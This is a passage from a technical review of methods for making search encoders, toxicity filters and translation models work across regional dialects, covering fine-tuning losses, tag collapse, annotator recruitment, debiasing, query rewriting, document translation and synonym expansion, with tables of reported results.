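Human-written Bavarian was harder than artificial Bavarian at every stage, but fine-tuning on GPT-4o's translations raised its score more, by 0.48 compared with 0.37 for the artificial text. Training on artificial text therefore helped with real dialect, although testing on artificial text overstated the final score. The sample is small, and the published percentages are more consistent with 73 queries than with 90.

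The team also replaced a growing share of the words in 39 German sentences with Bavarian ones. Results stayed good with up to 60% of the words replaced, but when all were replaced, the encoder LaBSE ranked the right sentence first for only 46% of queries. Fine-tuning on the GPT-4o pairs raised this to 95%. A count of dialect words may understate the difficulty of a short search like *máquina de canguil* ("popcorn machine"), where the one regional word names the subject.

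Finding a translation is also easier than finding an answer, because an answer may not resemble the question. The MessIRve encoder was fine-tuned on real questions and answers, and its nDCG@10 rose by only .028. Spanish has no published equivalent of the German experiment.

### Pulling one word towards another

Many regional differences in Spanish come down to one noun, and *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a fine-tuning method for such differences. The researchers worked on image generators, in which a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors and a decoder makes a picture from them. Their paired prompts differ in one word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks", and speakers of five English dialects checked that both mean the same. Dialect words hurt the performance of all 17 image and video generators they tested more in short prompts than in detailed ones,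 which suggests that short searches are at risk too.

Let *E* be the encoder in training and *E₀* a frozen copy of the original. For each dialect prompt *d* and its standard version *s*, the dialect loss is

L_dialect = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − cos(E(d_i), E₀(s_i))]

This pulls the new vector for the dialect prompt towards the old vector for the standard one. For Chile, *una bolsa de cabritas* would move towards *una bolsa de palomitas* ("a bag of popcorn"). But *cabritas* also means "little goats", and this loss alone would push goats towards popcorn. So for prompts *m* that use such a word in its standard sense, another loss keeps the vector where it was:

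L_polysemy = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − cos(E(m_i), E₀(m_i))]

A further loss protects ordinary text. The program compares each ordinary caption with a fixed set of images and turns the similarities into probabilities, once with the old encoder (P) and once with the new one (Q). It then penalises any change:

L_KL = average over captions of Σ_j Q_j log(Q_j / P_j)

The table shows how each part affected Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the pictures match the meaning of the prompt.

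| Training | Ordinary captions | Ambiguous words in their standard sense | Dialect prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 72.8 | 57.8 |
| L_dialect | 67.1 | 46.3 | 78.0 |
| L_dialect and L_KL | 71.7 | 53.4 | 78.1 |
| All three losses | 74.8 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuning the decoder instead | 65.0 | 52.1 | 60.9 |

Used alone, the dialect loss closed the gap with the original model's score of 77.9 on standard prompts, but it seriously harmed the model's handling of standard meanings. Adding the other two losses repaired nearly all of that harm. Fine-tuning the decoder gained little, so most of the trouble was in the encoder.

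The method needs a list of word pairs and probably does little for words that aren't on it. The database that Kawasaki used could supply the pairs for Spanish. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same results with captions in place of images in the third loss, so the method could work for an encoder that only handles text. A search engine might not have to rebuild its index, because the loss moves dialect queries towards positions in the old encoder's space, where the stored passage vectors already are. Nobody has tested this on search.

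### When a regional setting takes over

Adapting a model to one variety can change how it handles the others. The clearest Spanish example comes from translation models, which generate text, unlike search encoders. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues fine-tuned Google's MADLAD-400 model once for Peninsular and once for Latin American Spanish. A tag at the start of the input text sets the original model's output language, and each new model got an additional tag for its variety.

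For each variety, the researchers used the original model to translate about 1.2 million human-written web sentences into eight other languages, then trained it to translate them back, so that all the Spanish it learned to produce in these pairs was written by people. They added some human translations, mainly from Tatoeba, a website where volunteers translate sentences. To limit the loss of existing abilities, they made a quarter of the training mixture the original model's own translations into other languages and general Spanish. Training changed only small added sets of weights, 1.6% of the model's size, and took 22 hours for the final Peninsular model and 17.5 for the Latin American one.

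The team wrote 97 short English sentences to test the Peninsular model and 89 to test the Latin American one. The table shows how often each model made the expected choice.

| Test sentences | Peninsular: before | Peninsular: after | Latin American: before | Latin American: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal plural "you" | 10% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Formal "you" | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyday vocabulary | 62% | 97% | 74% | 83% |
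| No "you" in the sentence | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The Peninsular model gained the most, but it also overused *vosotros*. In the last row, it addressed the reader this way in 30% of sentences that should address nobody. Blogs in Spain often use phrases like *os comentamos* ("we're telling you"), and the English version may contain no "you", so the model learned to add one. Removing 18,964 of these pairs didn't improve the score.

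The result also depended heavily on a minority of the data. An earlier version that replaced some web sentences with human translations from Tatoeba used *vosotros* for the informal plural only 32% of the time, because those translations often use *ustedes*.

The team calls the more general problem *tag collapse*. After fine-tuning, the tag for general Spanish had drifted to the new variety. It gave exactly the same translation as the new tag for 87% of sentences in the Peninsular model and 84% in the Latin American one. The new tag had started as a copy of the general one, both used the same adjusted weights, and little in the training data required them to produce different output.

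The team found a remedy while training a similar model for Asturian, Aragonese and Aranese, three smaller languages of Spain. They gave it each source sentence twice, once with the new tag and a human translation, and once with the old tag and the original model's translation. They also let the tags' vectors change ten times as fast as the other weights. After that, the new Asturian tag and the Spanish one gave the same output for only 0.1% of sentences. But Asturian differs from Spanish more than Peninsular Spanish differs from Latin American Spanish, and the team hasn't tried this on the Spanish models.

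All the models also became slightly worse at translating between other languages. They lost 0.6 to 0.7 points on chrF++, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Raising the share of the original model's translations from 25% to 40% barely helped.

Most encoders have no tag for regional variety, so they have less to keep varieties apart than models that do. A developer who fine-tunes a Spanish encoder on Mexican text should therefore test it on Argentine and Peninsular text before and after.

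### Repairing a classifier

More regional text is only part of the remedy, because a filter with a good encoder can still copy its annotators' mistakes. The filter also needs labels from people who know the variety. As a rough indication of the gain, classifiers in Castillo-López and colleagues' comparison scored 7 to 18 points higher when trained on tweets from the right region than when trained on tweets from the other region.

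Most of the effort goes into finding and training annotators. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech data in African languages, reports that the usual crowdwork platforms had no suitable annotators, so the team recruited and trained native speakers and appointed one to lead the work in each language. For *BIDWESH* (2025), a Bangla dataset, experts in three regional dialects translated the same 3,061 sentences and then labelled their own versions. This allows direct comparison between dialects, but translated posts will probably contain few insults that exist only in one region.

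Local annotators also need enough votes to decide the labels. If a fifth of the annotators are Chilean and three annotators, chosen at random, label each post, Chileans are in the majority for only about 10% of posts (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tried three later corrections on English posts on the border between hateful and offensive, where annotators disagreed, and none restored accuracy. It concludes that the improvement has to come from who labels the posts.

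Language models would be cheaper annotators than people, but they can reproduce racial stereotypes in their labels, according to *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). The study tested 19 models and included texts with the same content in African American Language (AAL) and standard English.

Other researchers have kept the biased labels and changed the training. Iftimie and Zinn (2025), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, a report they wrote in 2020, trained an encoder together with two classifiers. One detected abuse, and the other, the adversary, guessed whether a tweet was in AAL. They then adjusted the encoder to reduce

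α L_abuse + (1 − α) L_confusion

where L_confusion is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being in AAL. The aim is an encoder whose vectors reveal nothing about dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell from 83% to mostly below 35%, yet the share of AAL tweets wrongly called abusive hardly moved, from 8.9% to 8.7%.

The method had a larger effect once both dialects had the same mix of harmful and harmless training tweets. The share of AAL tweets wrongly called abusive then fell from 10.7% to 8.6%, but the share wrongly called hateful rose from 1.5% to 4.4%. Among the other tweets, the share wrongly called hateful rose from 2.3% to 5.8%. Results for the two groups became more equal partly because the filter wrongly called more tweets from both groups hateful.

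Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared such training methods with correcting the labels. They used GPT-3 to translate AAL tweets labeled "toxic" into mainstream English. If a classifier classified the translation as harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and three of the researchers agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50.

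| Training | AAL tweets wrongly flagged | F1 | Tweets flagged: African American minus white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 92.3 | 5.4 points |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 92.3 | 5.1 points |
| Only the third of tweets hardest to learn | 13.7% | 92.6 | 5.3 points |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 91.6 | 3.7 points |

Correcting 12% of the labels helped more than any change to the training, but it lowered F1 by 0.7 points. That drop may not reflect worse performance, because the test labels contain the same mistakes. The team presents this only as a demonstration, warns against using GPT-3's translations in practice, and recommends recruiting AAL speakers or experts.

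Training a classifier to depend less on swear words lowered its F1 more, from 92.3 to 85.6, though it also cut the share of harmless tweets with swear words that it flagged from 65% to 44%. Training a classifier to ignore *boludo* may likewise reduce its overall performance.

### One model for all or one for each variety

In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) used a general classifier to screen every tweet. If it flagged a tweet that a dialect detector rated at least 60% likely to be in African American Language, a second classifier, pretrained further on tweets by African American authors, made the final decision. They reported much less racial bias with little loss of accuracy.

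This design can only cancel a flag, so it cannot catch abuse that the general classifier missed. The special classifier also learned from the old labels, and in one of the datasets 98% of the AAL tweets were labeled toxic. Only about 13 (2.5%) of the 502 AAL tweets in that dataset's test set counted as harmless, which is too few to measure false alarms reliably.

A Spanish-language platform could choose a classifier for each post by the account's country instead of guessing the variety from a few words. This fails for people who have moved and for conversations between countries, but it would be more reliable than running a dialect detector on single sentences. The platform could keep one shared encoder and add a small classifier for each country that has enough labelled posts.

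For search, one encoder for all varieties looks better on present evidence. It needs only one index, and countries with little text benefit from what the model learns from their neighbours. However, countries with more text could dominate training. In CEREAL, Spain has 155 times as many documents as Nicaragua. Sampling each country in proportion to the square root of its number of documents would reduce that ratio to about 12, but each Nicaraguan page would then appear about 12 times as often as each page from Spain. Repetition doesn't add new sentences, so a word that occurs seven times would still have only seven contexts.

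### Artificial dialect and stereotypes

Where real text is scarce, developers may have a language model write it. The German results show that this can help, but they concern short sentences with a known meaning. When the content is not specified, models often produce clichés. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-generated AAL text reflected stereotypes of African Americans and had a more positive tone than human writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that models can also remove dialect without being asked.

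A search encoder trained on stereotyped text might associate Argentine Spanish with football and *asado*. The danger is greater for a content filter. If invented Caribbean posts are full of swearing, the filter may treat Caribbean spelling as a sign of abuse. It may also miss real threats if the invented posts are all cheerful.

Human-written text can also exaggerate a dialect, depending on how developers select it. Deas and colleagues found many hip hop lyrics among the AAL documents in C4. For their Peninsular model, de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues deliberately favoured sentences with regional features, which made up 30% of the selection. This may be another reason the model overuses *vosotros*. Most sentences by Spaniards or Mexicans contain no regional marker, so training data should include plenty of those too.

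## Translating or rewriting regional text before search

Search engines can also handle regional wording without retraining the encoder, either by changing the text it receives or by adding a second search method.

| Remedy | What goes in | What comes out | How meaning can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | *cómo renovar mi brevete* | *cómo renovar mi licencia de conducir* | the rewriter picks the wrong meaning or drops a detail |
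| Document translation | a page in a regional variety | the same page in the standard, for the index | regional words stay untranslated or come out wrong |
| Query expansion | *horario bondi* | *horario bondi autobús* | an added word has another meaning elsewhere |
| Combined retrieval | the query, unchanged | one ranking merged from a lexical and a dense one | nothing in the text changes, but poor matches from either method can rise |

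### Rewriting the query

A language model or a set of rules rewrites the user's question in the standard variety before the search. Rewriting works best when the question gives enough context. For *asiento para guagua*, the rewriter has to choose between a baby's seat and a bus seat, and if it chooses wrongly, the search runs without the original word. *Generative Query Expansion with Multilingual LLMs for Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval* (2025) describes the same problem in search across languages, where short, ambiguous queries lead to translation errors.

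A fluent rewrite can still be wrong. In *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025), three native speakers rated the form and meaning of standard Greek versions of dialect proverbs separately. They preferred GPT-4o combined with hand-written rules to the other set-ups about 90% of the time, but that preference doesn't show that its rewrites were correct.

Rewriting can also cause new errors. In *ViDia2Std* (2026), standardising Vietnamese dialect sentences improved a sentiment classifier overall, but made it misclassify 80 sentences (5% of the test) that it had previously got right. A search engine can limit such damage by searching with both the original and the rewritten query and merging the results.

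### Questions about privacy policies

*A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) adds a check to the rewriting step. A language model acting as a dialect expert translates the question into Standard American English, using a short description of the dialect. The same model, acting as a privacy expert, then answers from a passage of the policy. The dialect expert compares the answer with the original question and can send it back for revision up to twice.

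Tests of the system used two sets of questions that Multi-VALUE's rules had rewritten in 50 English dialects. The table gives F1 for GPT-4o-mini on one set, PrivacyQA, where the model decides whether a sentence from an app's policy answers the question. The dialect column averages the five dialects on which the ordinary models did worst.

| Set-up | Standard American English | Five dialects | Gap |
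|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction, no examples | .394 | .324 | .070 |
| Two roles, no examples | .601 | .584 | .017 |
| One instruction with examples | .605 | .557 | .048 |
| Two roles with examples | .611 | .596 | .015 |

The paper's headline gain, from .394 to .601, is for Standard American English, which needed no translation. Most of that gain must come from the longer instructions and the second look at the answer. The results with examples are better evidence about dialect, because the standard score hardly changes while the gap falls by about two thirds. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since the team picked the five weakest dialects and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average. The method also failed in one case, DeepSeek-R1 with examples, where the largest difference between varieties grew from .064 to .073.

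When given no examples, the dialect expert overrode the first answer for 23% of questions. About 63% of these changes corrected an error and 24% introduced one, so the check made a correct answer wrong for roughly one question in 18. Removing the description of the dialect lowered the final F1, averaged over the dialects, from .597 to .589, so the method would work almost as well on a platform that doesn't know a user's dialect.

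Questions converted to dialect with Multi-VALUE are easier to translate than real ones. The tool changes grammar and keeps most of the words, so the model mainly has to undo its rules. The team read more than 500 translations and found no invented content, but that result may not hold for regional vocabulary. The system also received the policy passage with each question, so it didn't have to search for it.

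### Translating the documents

A search engine can translate its pages once, before any query arrives. Litschko, Kraus and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* on WikiDIR, a dataset they built from Wikipedia articles in seven regional languages and dialects: Low German, Alemannic, Bavarian, North Frisian, Saterfrisian, Ripuarian and Rhine Franconian. Each query is the standard German title of an article, and the documents are the first 200 tokens of the dialect articles. This reverses the usual problem, in which the user writes in a regional variety and the pages are in the standard one.

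Munich is *München* in standard German, *Minga* in Bavarian and *Münsche* in Ripuarian. Dialect articles often give the standard name in their first sentence, so the team removed it to stop systems from matching that word.

The team generated the relevance labels automatically. A document counts as relevant only if it contains the article's dialect title as an exact phrase, and its BM25 score for that title sets its grade. The article itself gets the highest grade.

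The tests included two neural systems built on the multilingual encoder mBERT. MonoBERT reorders the first 100 results from BM25, while ColBERT searches the whole collection and keeps one vector per word piece. The table shows average nDCG@10 over the seven varieties.

| System | Training | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | .737 |
| Llama-3 8B, reordering BM25's results | none for this task | .723 |
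| MonoBERT | standard German only | .618 |
| MonoBERT | each dialect's own articles | .685 |
| ColBERT | standard German only | .764 |
| ColBERT | each dialect's own articles | .785 |

In the paper's table, ColBERT trained only on standard German beat BM25, although the text describes fine-tuned ColBERT as the only neural system to do so. The version trained on standard German was ahead of BM25 in five of the seven varieties and behind in Low German and Ripuarian. MonoBERT made BM25's ranking worse, even after dialect training.

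BM25's score is probably inflated, because BM25 helped to produce the labels and largely reproduces those labels where the German and dialect titles are spelled alike. In Low German it reached .905. On a separate set of queries whose titles have known spelling variants, it averaged only .390 over five varieties, and .353 when documents with any of the variants counted as relevant. Its scores also varied within Alemannic. It reached .831 on articles in Swabian and .538 on those in Central Alemannic, though only 221 articles were in Central Alemannic.

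The team also continued mBERT's pretraining on dialect text before fine-tuning, trying four ways of mixing either one dialect or all seven with standard German. For ColBERT, all four lowered the average, to between .752 and .774. Alternating between batches of German and one dialect raised Alemannic from .770 to .796 and Bavarian from .859 to .878, but lowered Ripuarian from .670 to .597. The effect depended on the amount of text. All four mixtures helped North Frisian, which has about 12,600 training articles, but hurt Saterfrisian, Ripuarian and Rhine Franconian, which have fewer than 3,000 each.

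Translation had a much larger effect. Llama-3 8B translated the documents into standard German, and the team trained and tested the neural systems on the translations. The table covers the queries with known spelling variants and counts a document as relevant if it contains any variant.

| System | Dialect documents | Translated documents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | .353 | .642 | .289 |
| MonoBERT | .325 | .578 | .253 |
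| ColBERT | .411 | .576 | .165 |

When only the article's own title counted, the gains were .238, .203 and .147. Translation raised the share of relevant documents containing the German query as an exact phrase from 25% to 72%, which is enough to explain why BM25 gained most and scored higher than both neural systems.

The main weakness of this result is that Llama-3 was pretrained on Wikipedia. Its training data probably included many of these articles, with the opening sentences in which *Minga* appears next to *München*. The team removed those hints from the test, but Llama-3 could already have learned from them. A Bavarian guesthouse's website, which has no such hints, could be much harder to translate.

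The test also favours translation. It counts a document as relevant only if it contains the title, which the translator is meant to restore to its German form, whereas real questions depend on more than one name.

In Litschko and colleagues' examples of errors, Llama-3 handled regional spelling better than regional words. It left *Weinberl* (Bavarian for "raisin") untranslated and turned the Alemannic *Räbbau* ("winegrowing") into *Rebbaubegriff* instead of *Weinbau*. For Spanish, this suggests that a model would handle *tamo* for *estamos* more easily than *canguil* for *palomitas*.

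### Why the gains differ between German and AAL

Translating AAL health questions into mainstream English helped only three of the six retrievers that Tang and colleagues tested. This differs from the WikiDIR results, probably for several reasons.

German dialect spelling changes most words, including the ones users search for. The AAL questions were long and kept most of their medical terms, so there was less for translation to correct.

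The gain in WikiDIR also varied by retriever, and was largest for BM25 and smallest for ColBERT, the strongest system before translation. Similarly, the stronger encoders in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* gained nothing at any depth from the first result to the first 100. Litschko and colleagues tested no recent large embedding model. Such a model might have matched *Minga* with *München* without translation, and so gained little from it.

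The translators also had different tasks, with Llama-3 working on familiar encyclopedia articles and GPT-5-mini interpreting patients' descriptions of symptoms, where omitting a detail can suggest a different illness. Part of the gap on natural AAL questions comes from what patients asked about, which translation doesn't change.

A useful next test would be to run WikiDIR's original and translated documents through one of the encoders from the health study. If translation gave that encoder almost no gain, the strength of the retriever would explain much of the contrast.

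### Adding regional synonyms

Query expansion keeps the user's word and adds others. Someone in Buenos Aires might search for *horario bondi* ("bus timetable"), but *Bondi* is also a beach in Sydney. The added words could come from a list of regional words for "bus", such as *autobús*, *colectivo* (Argentina), *camión* (Mexico) and *guagua* (the Caribbean and the Canary Islands).

The table gives BM25 scores in an index of 14,047,759 passages, the size of MessIRve's. For illustration, *horario* occurs in 15,000 passages, *bondi* in 100, *autobús* in 20,000, *colectivo* in 50,000, *camión* in 18,000 and *guagua* in 500. Each passage has average length and contains each matching word once.

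| Passage and the words it matches | *horario bondi* | with *autobús* added | with all four added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night bus timetable (*horario, autobús*), the right answer | 6.84 | 13.40 | 13.40 |
| Bondi Beach (*bondi*) | 11.85 | 11.85 | 11.85 |
| Truck drivers' hours (*horario, camión*) | 6.84 | 6.84 | 13.50 |
| Collective agreement on working hours (*horario, colectivo*) | 6.84 | 6.84 | 12.48 |
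| A baby's sleeping times (*horario, guagua*) | 6.84 | 6.84 | 17.08 |

Adding *autobús* to the query moves the right passage above the one about the beach and into first place, but adding all four words for bus drops it to third. *Camión* usually means a truck outside Mexico, and *guagua* means a baby in Chile. The Chilean page about a baby ranks first because BM25 gives the most weight to rare words like *guagua*.

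Giving the added words less weight than the original doesn't solve this, because the right passage also depends on an added word. Treating all five words for "bus" as one term removes the extra weight for rare words. All five then have a weight of about 5.07, and the right passage ties with the other three that contain *horario*. Choosing words by country works better here. With only *autobús* and *colectivo* added, the right passage ranks first and the collective agreement second. The drawback is that a useful Mexican page about a *camión* doesn't move up the ranking. That matters little when someone is searching for a local timetable, but a similar loss could matter in a search for a recipe.

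The database Kawasaki used could supply such lists after some filtering. Its six words for "car" include *máquina*, which usually means "machine", and it lists over a hundred words for some concepts.

A language model could supply the synonyms, but it tends to be weakest where they matter most. In Kawasaki's multiple-choice test, models did worse on concepts with many regional words. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, tested the underlying problem in English. They separated questions that a model could answer from those it couldn't, then had the same model expand both. On MS MARCO, adding a passage that Llama-3 8B had written as a guess at the answer changed nDCG@10, on a scale of 100, as follows:

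| Retriever | Questions the model could answer | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +4.0 | −1.1 |
| Contriever, a dense encoder | −8.2 | −14.1 |

The other dense encoder tested showed a similar trend, so expansion that helps lexical search can harm dense search. The effect of simply rewording the question depended less on the model's knowledge. With BM25, rewording raised scores by 1.8 points on familiar questions and did not change them on the rest.

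Expansions also favoured popular meanings. On one set of web searches, adding keywords lowered BM25's Recall@100 by 17.4 points for highly ambiguous queries and by 4.6 points for the others. In Spanish, the less popular meaning will often be the one used in a smaller country. The models in this study are old and contain less knowledge than current ones, but the newer models in Kawasaki's study still did poorly on Chilean words.

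A dictionary avoids invented words but has gaps. *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects* improved BM25 by adding dialect spellings, but only about 51% of the queries contained a keyword with a dictionary entry, and the rest did not improve.

### Combining lexical and dense retrieval

A search engine can send the query to BM25 and to an encoder and merge the two rankings. A common formula uses only the ranks:

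score(D) = Σ_m 1 / (60 + rank_m(D))

The sum runs over the methods *m* that returned passage *D*. For *requisitos para brevete*, suppose a ministry page that uses the word *brevete* is second in the lexical ranking and 40th in the dense one. It scores 1/62 + 1/100 = 0.026, more than any passage that only one method returned. The page about the *licencia de conducir* is first in the dense ranking and absent from the lexical one, so it scores 1/61 = 0.016. The biography of a footballer who lost his *brevete* is first in the lexical ranking and absent from the dense one, so it gets the same score, and a reranker would have to separate the two.

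The best reason to combine the methods is that they fail on different queries. In the Bengali farm study, *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, BM25 found 51% of the relevant documents in its first ten results. The dense retriever found 46%, even though it nearly failed on colloquial questions.

How much adding lexical search can help depends on the encoder. In the MessIRve tests by Valentini and colleagues, OpenAI's encoder missed 8% of questions and E5-large missed 13.5%, so lexical search could improve results on at most those questions. Many MessIRve questions contain no regional word, so there may be more room for improvement on questions that do.

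### Translating only the training questions

Translation can also happen once, during training, so that live searches need none. Chari, MacAvaney and Ounis (2025), in *Improving Low-Resource Retrieval Effectiveness using Zero-Shot Linguistic Similarity Transfer*, used Google Translate to turn French training questions into Catalan, then fine-tuned three retrieval models on the Catalan questions and the original French passages. Like other training on regional text, this changes the encoder, but the aim is for a model that learns to connect one pair of related languages to also connect pairs it was not trained on.

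Before the training on Catalan, every system did worse on Catalan or Occitan questions about French passages than on French questions. The same happened with Sicilian questions about Italian passages, and with Cantonese, Afrikaans and Malay questions about passages in Mandarin, Dutch and Indonesian respectively. BM25's results dropped the most. The training improved the results for Catalan and most of the other pairs. Sicilian gained little, although it is closer to Catalan than any of the others except Occitan. Cantonese, which is unrelated to Catalan, gained the most.

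Linguistic similarity doesn't easily explain that order. All the training and test passages are translations of MS MARCO, so some of the gain may come from further training on the same kind of data. The results compare the new models only with the originals, not with a model fine-tuned on French questions and French passages, which would show how much the Catalan contributed. The new training also hurt BGE-M3 on web news in other languages. Its nDCG@20 for Persian documents fell from .459 to .392, while ColBERT-XM's rose from .231 to .283.

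Chari and colleagues did not test Spanish. A Spanish version could pair Mexican questions with Peninsular passages and measure whether Guatemalan questions also improve.

### Cost, delay and the choice of a norm

Translating documents in advance takes a lot of computation up front but adds no delay to a search. For an index of 14 million passages of 100 tokens each, a small model writing 5,000 tokens a second on one graphics processor would take a little over three days to translate everything, and new pages would add to the work. Keeping the original vectors as well as the translated ones doubles the size of the index. Each additional national standard requires another round of translation and another set of vectors.

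Query rewriting is easy to set up but delays every search. At 100 tokens a second, a 30-token rewrite takes 0.3 seconds, often longer than the search itself. Klisura and colleagues' system needs at least three model calls per question, which may be acceptable for a chat assistant but is slow for a search box. A synonym list or a BM25 search adds almost no delay, so these are the easiest remedies for a small site to try.

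Rewriting also requires choosing which variety to treat as standard. Klisura and colleagues acknowledge that translating into Standard American English can reinforce dominant norms at the expense of the dialect. In Spanish, rewriting can also make search results worse. If software changes the Peruvian word *brevete* (driver's license) to Spain's *carné de conducir*, a driver in Lima may get pages about Spanish law and miss the Peruvian ministry's page, which the original query would have found. Spanish has several standards, so no target is neutral. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues built separate translation models for Peninsular and Latin American Spanish partly so that neither would be the default.

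Expansion and combined retrieval largely avoid this problem because they keep the user's own word. Document translation can too, if the engine uses the translation only for matching and shows readers the original page. It may also help more people find regional writing. Litschko and colleagues point out that much knowledge about local people, traditions and food exists only in dialect documents, which users searching in the standard variety may never find.
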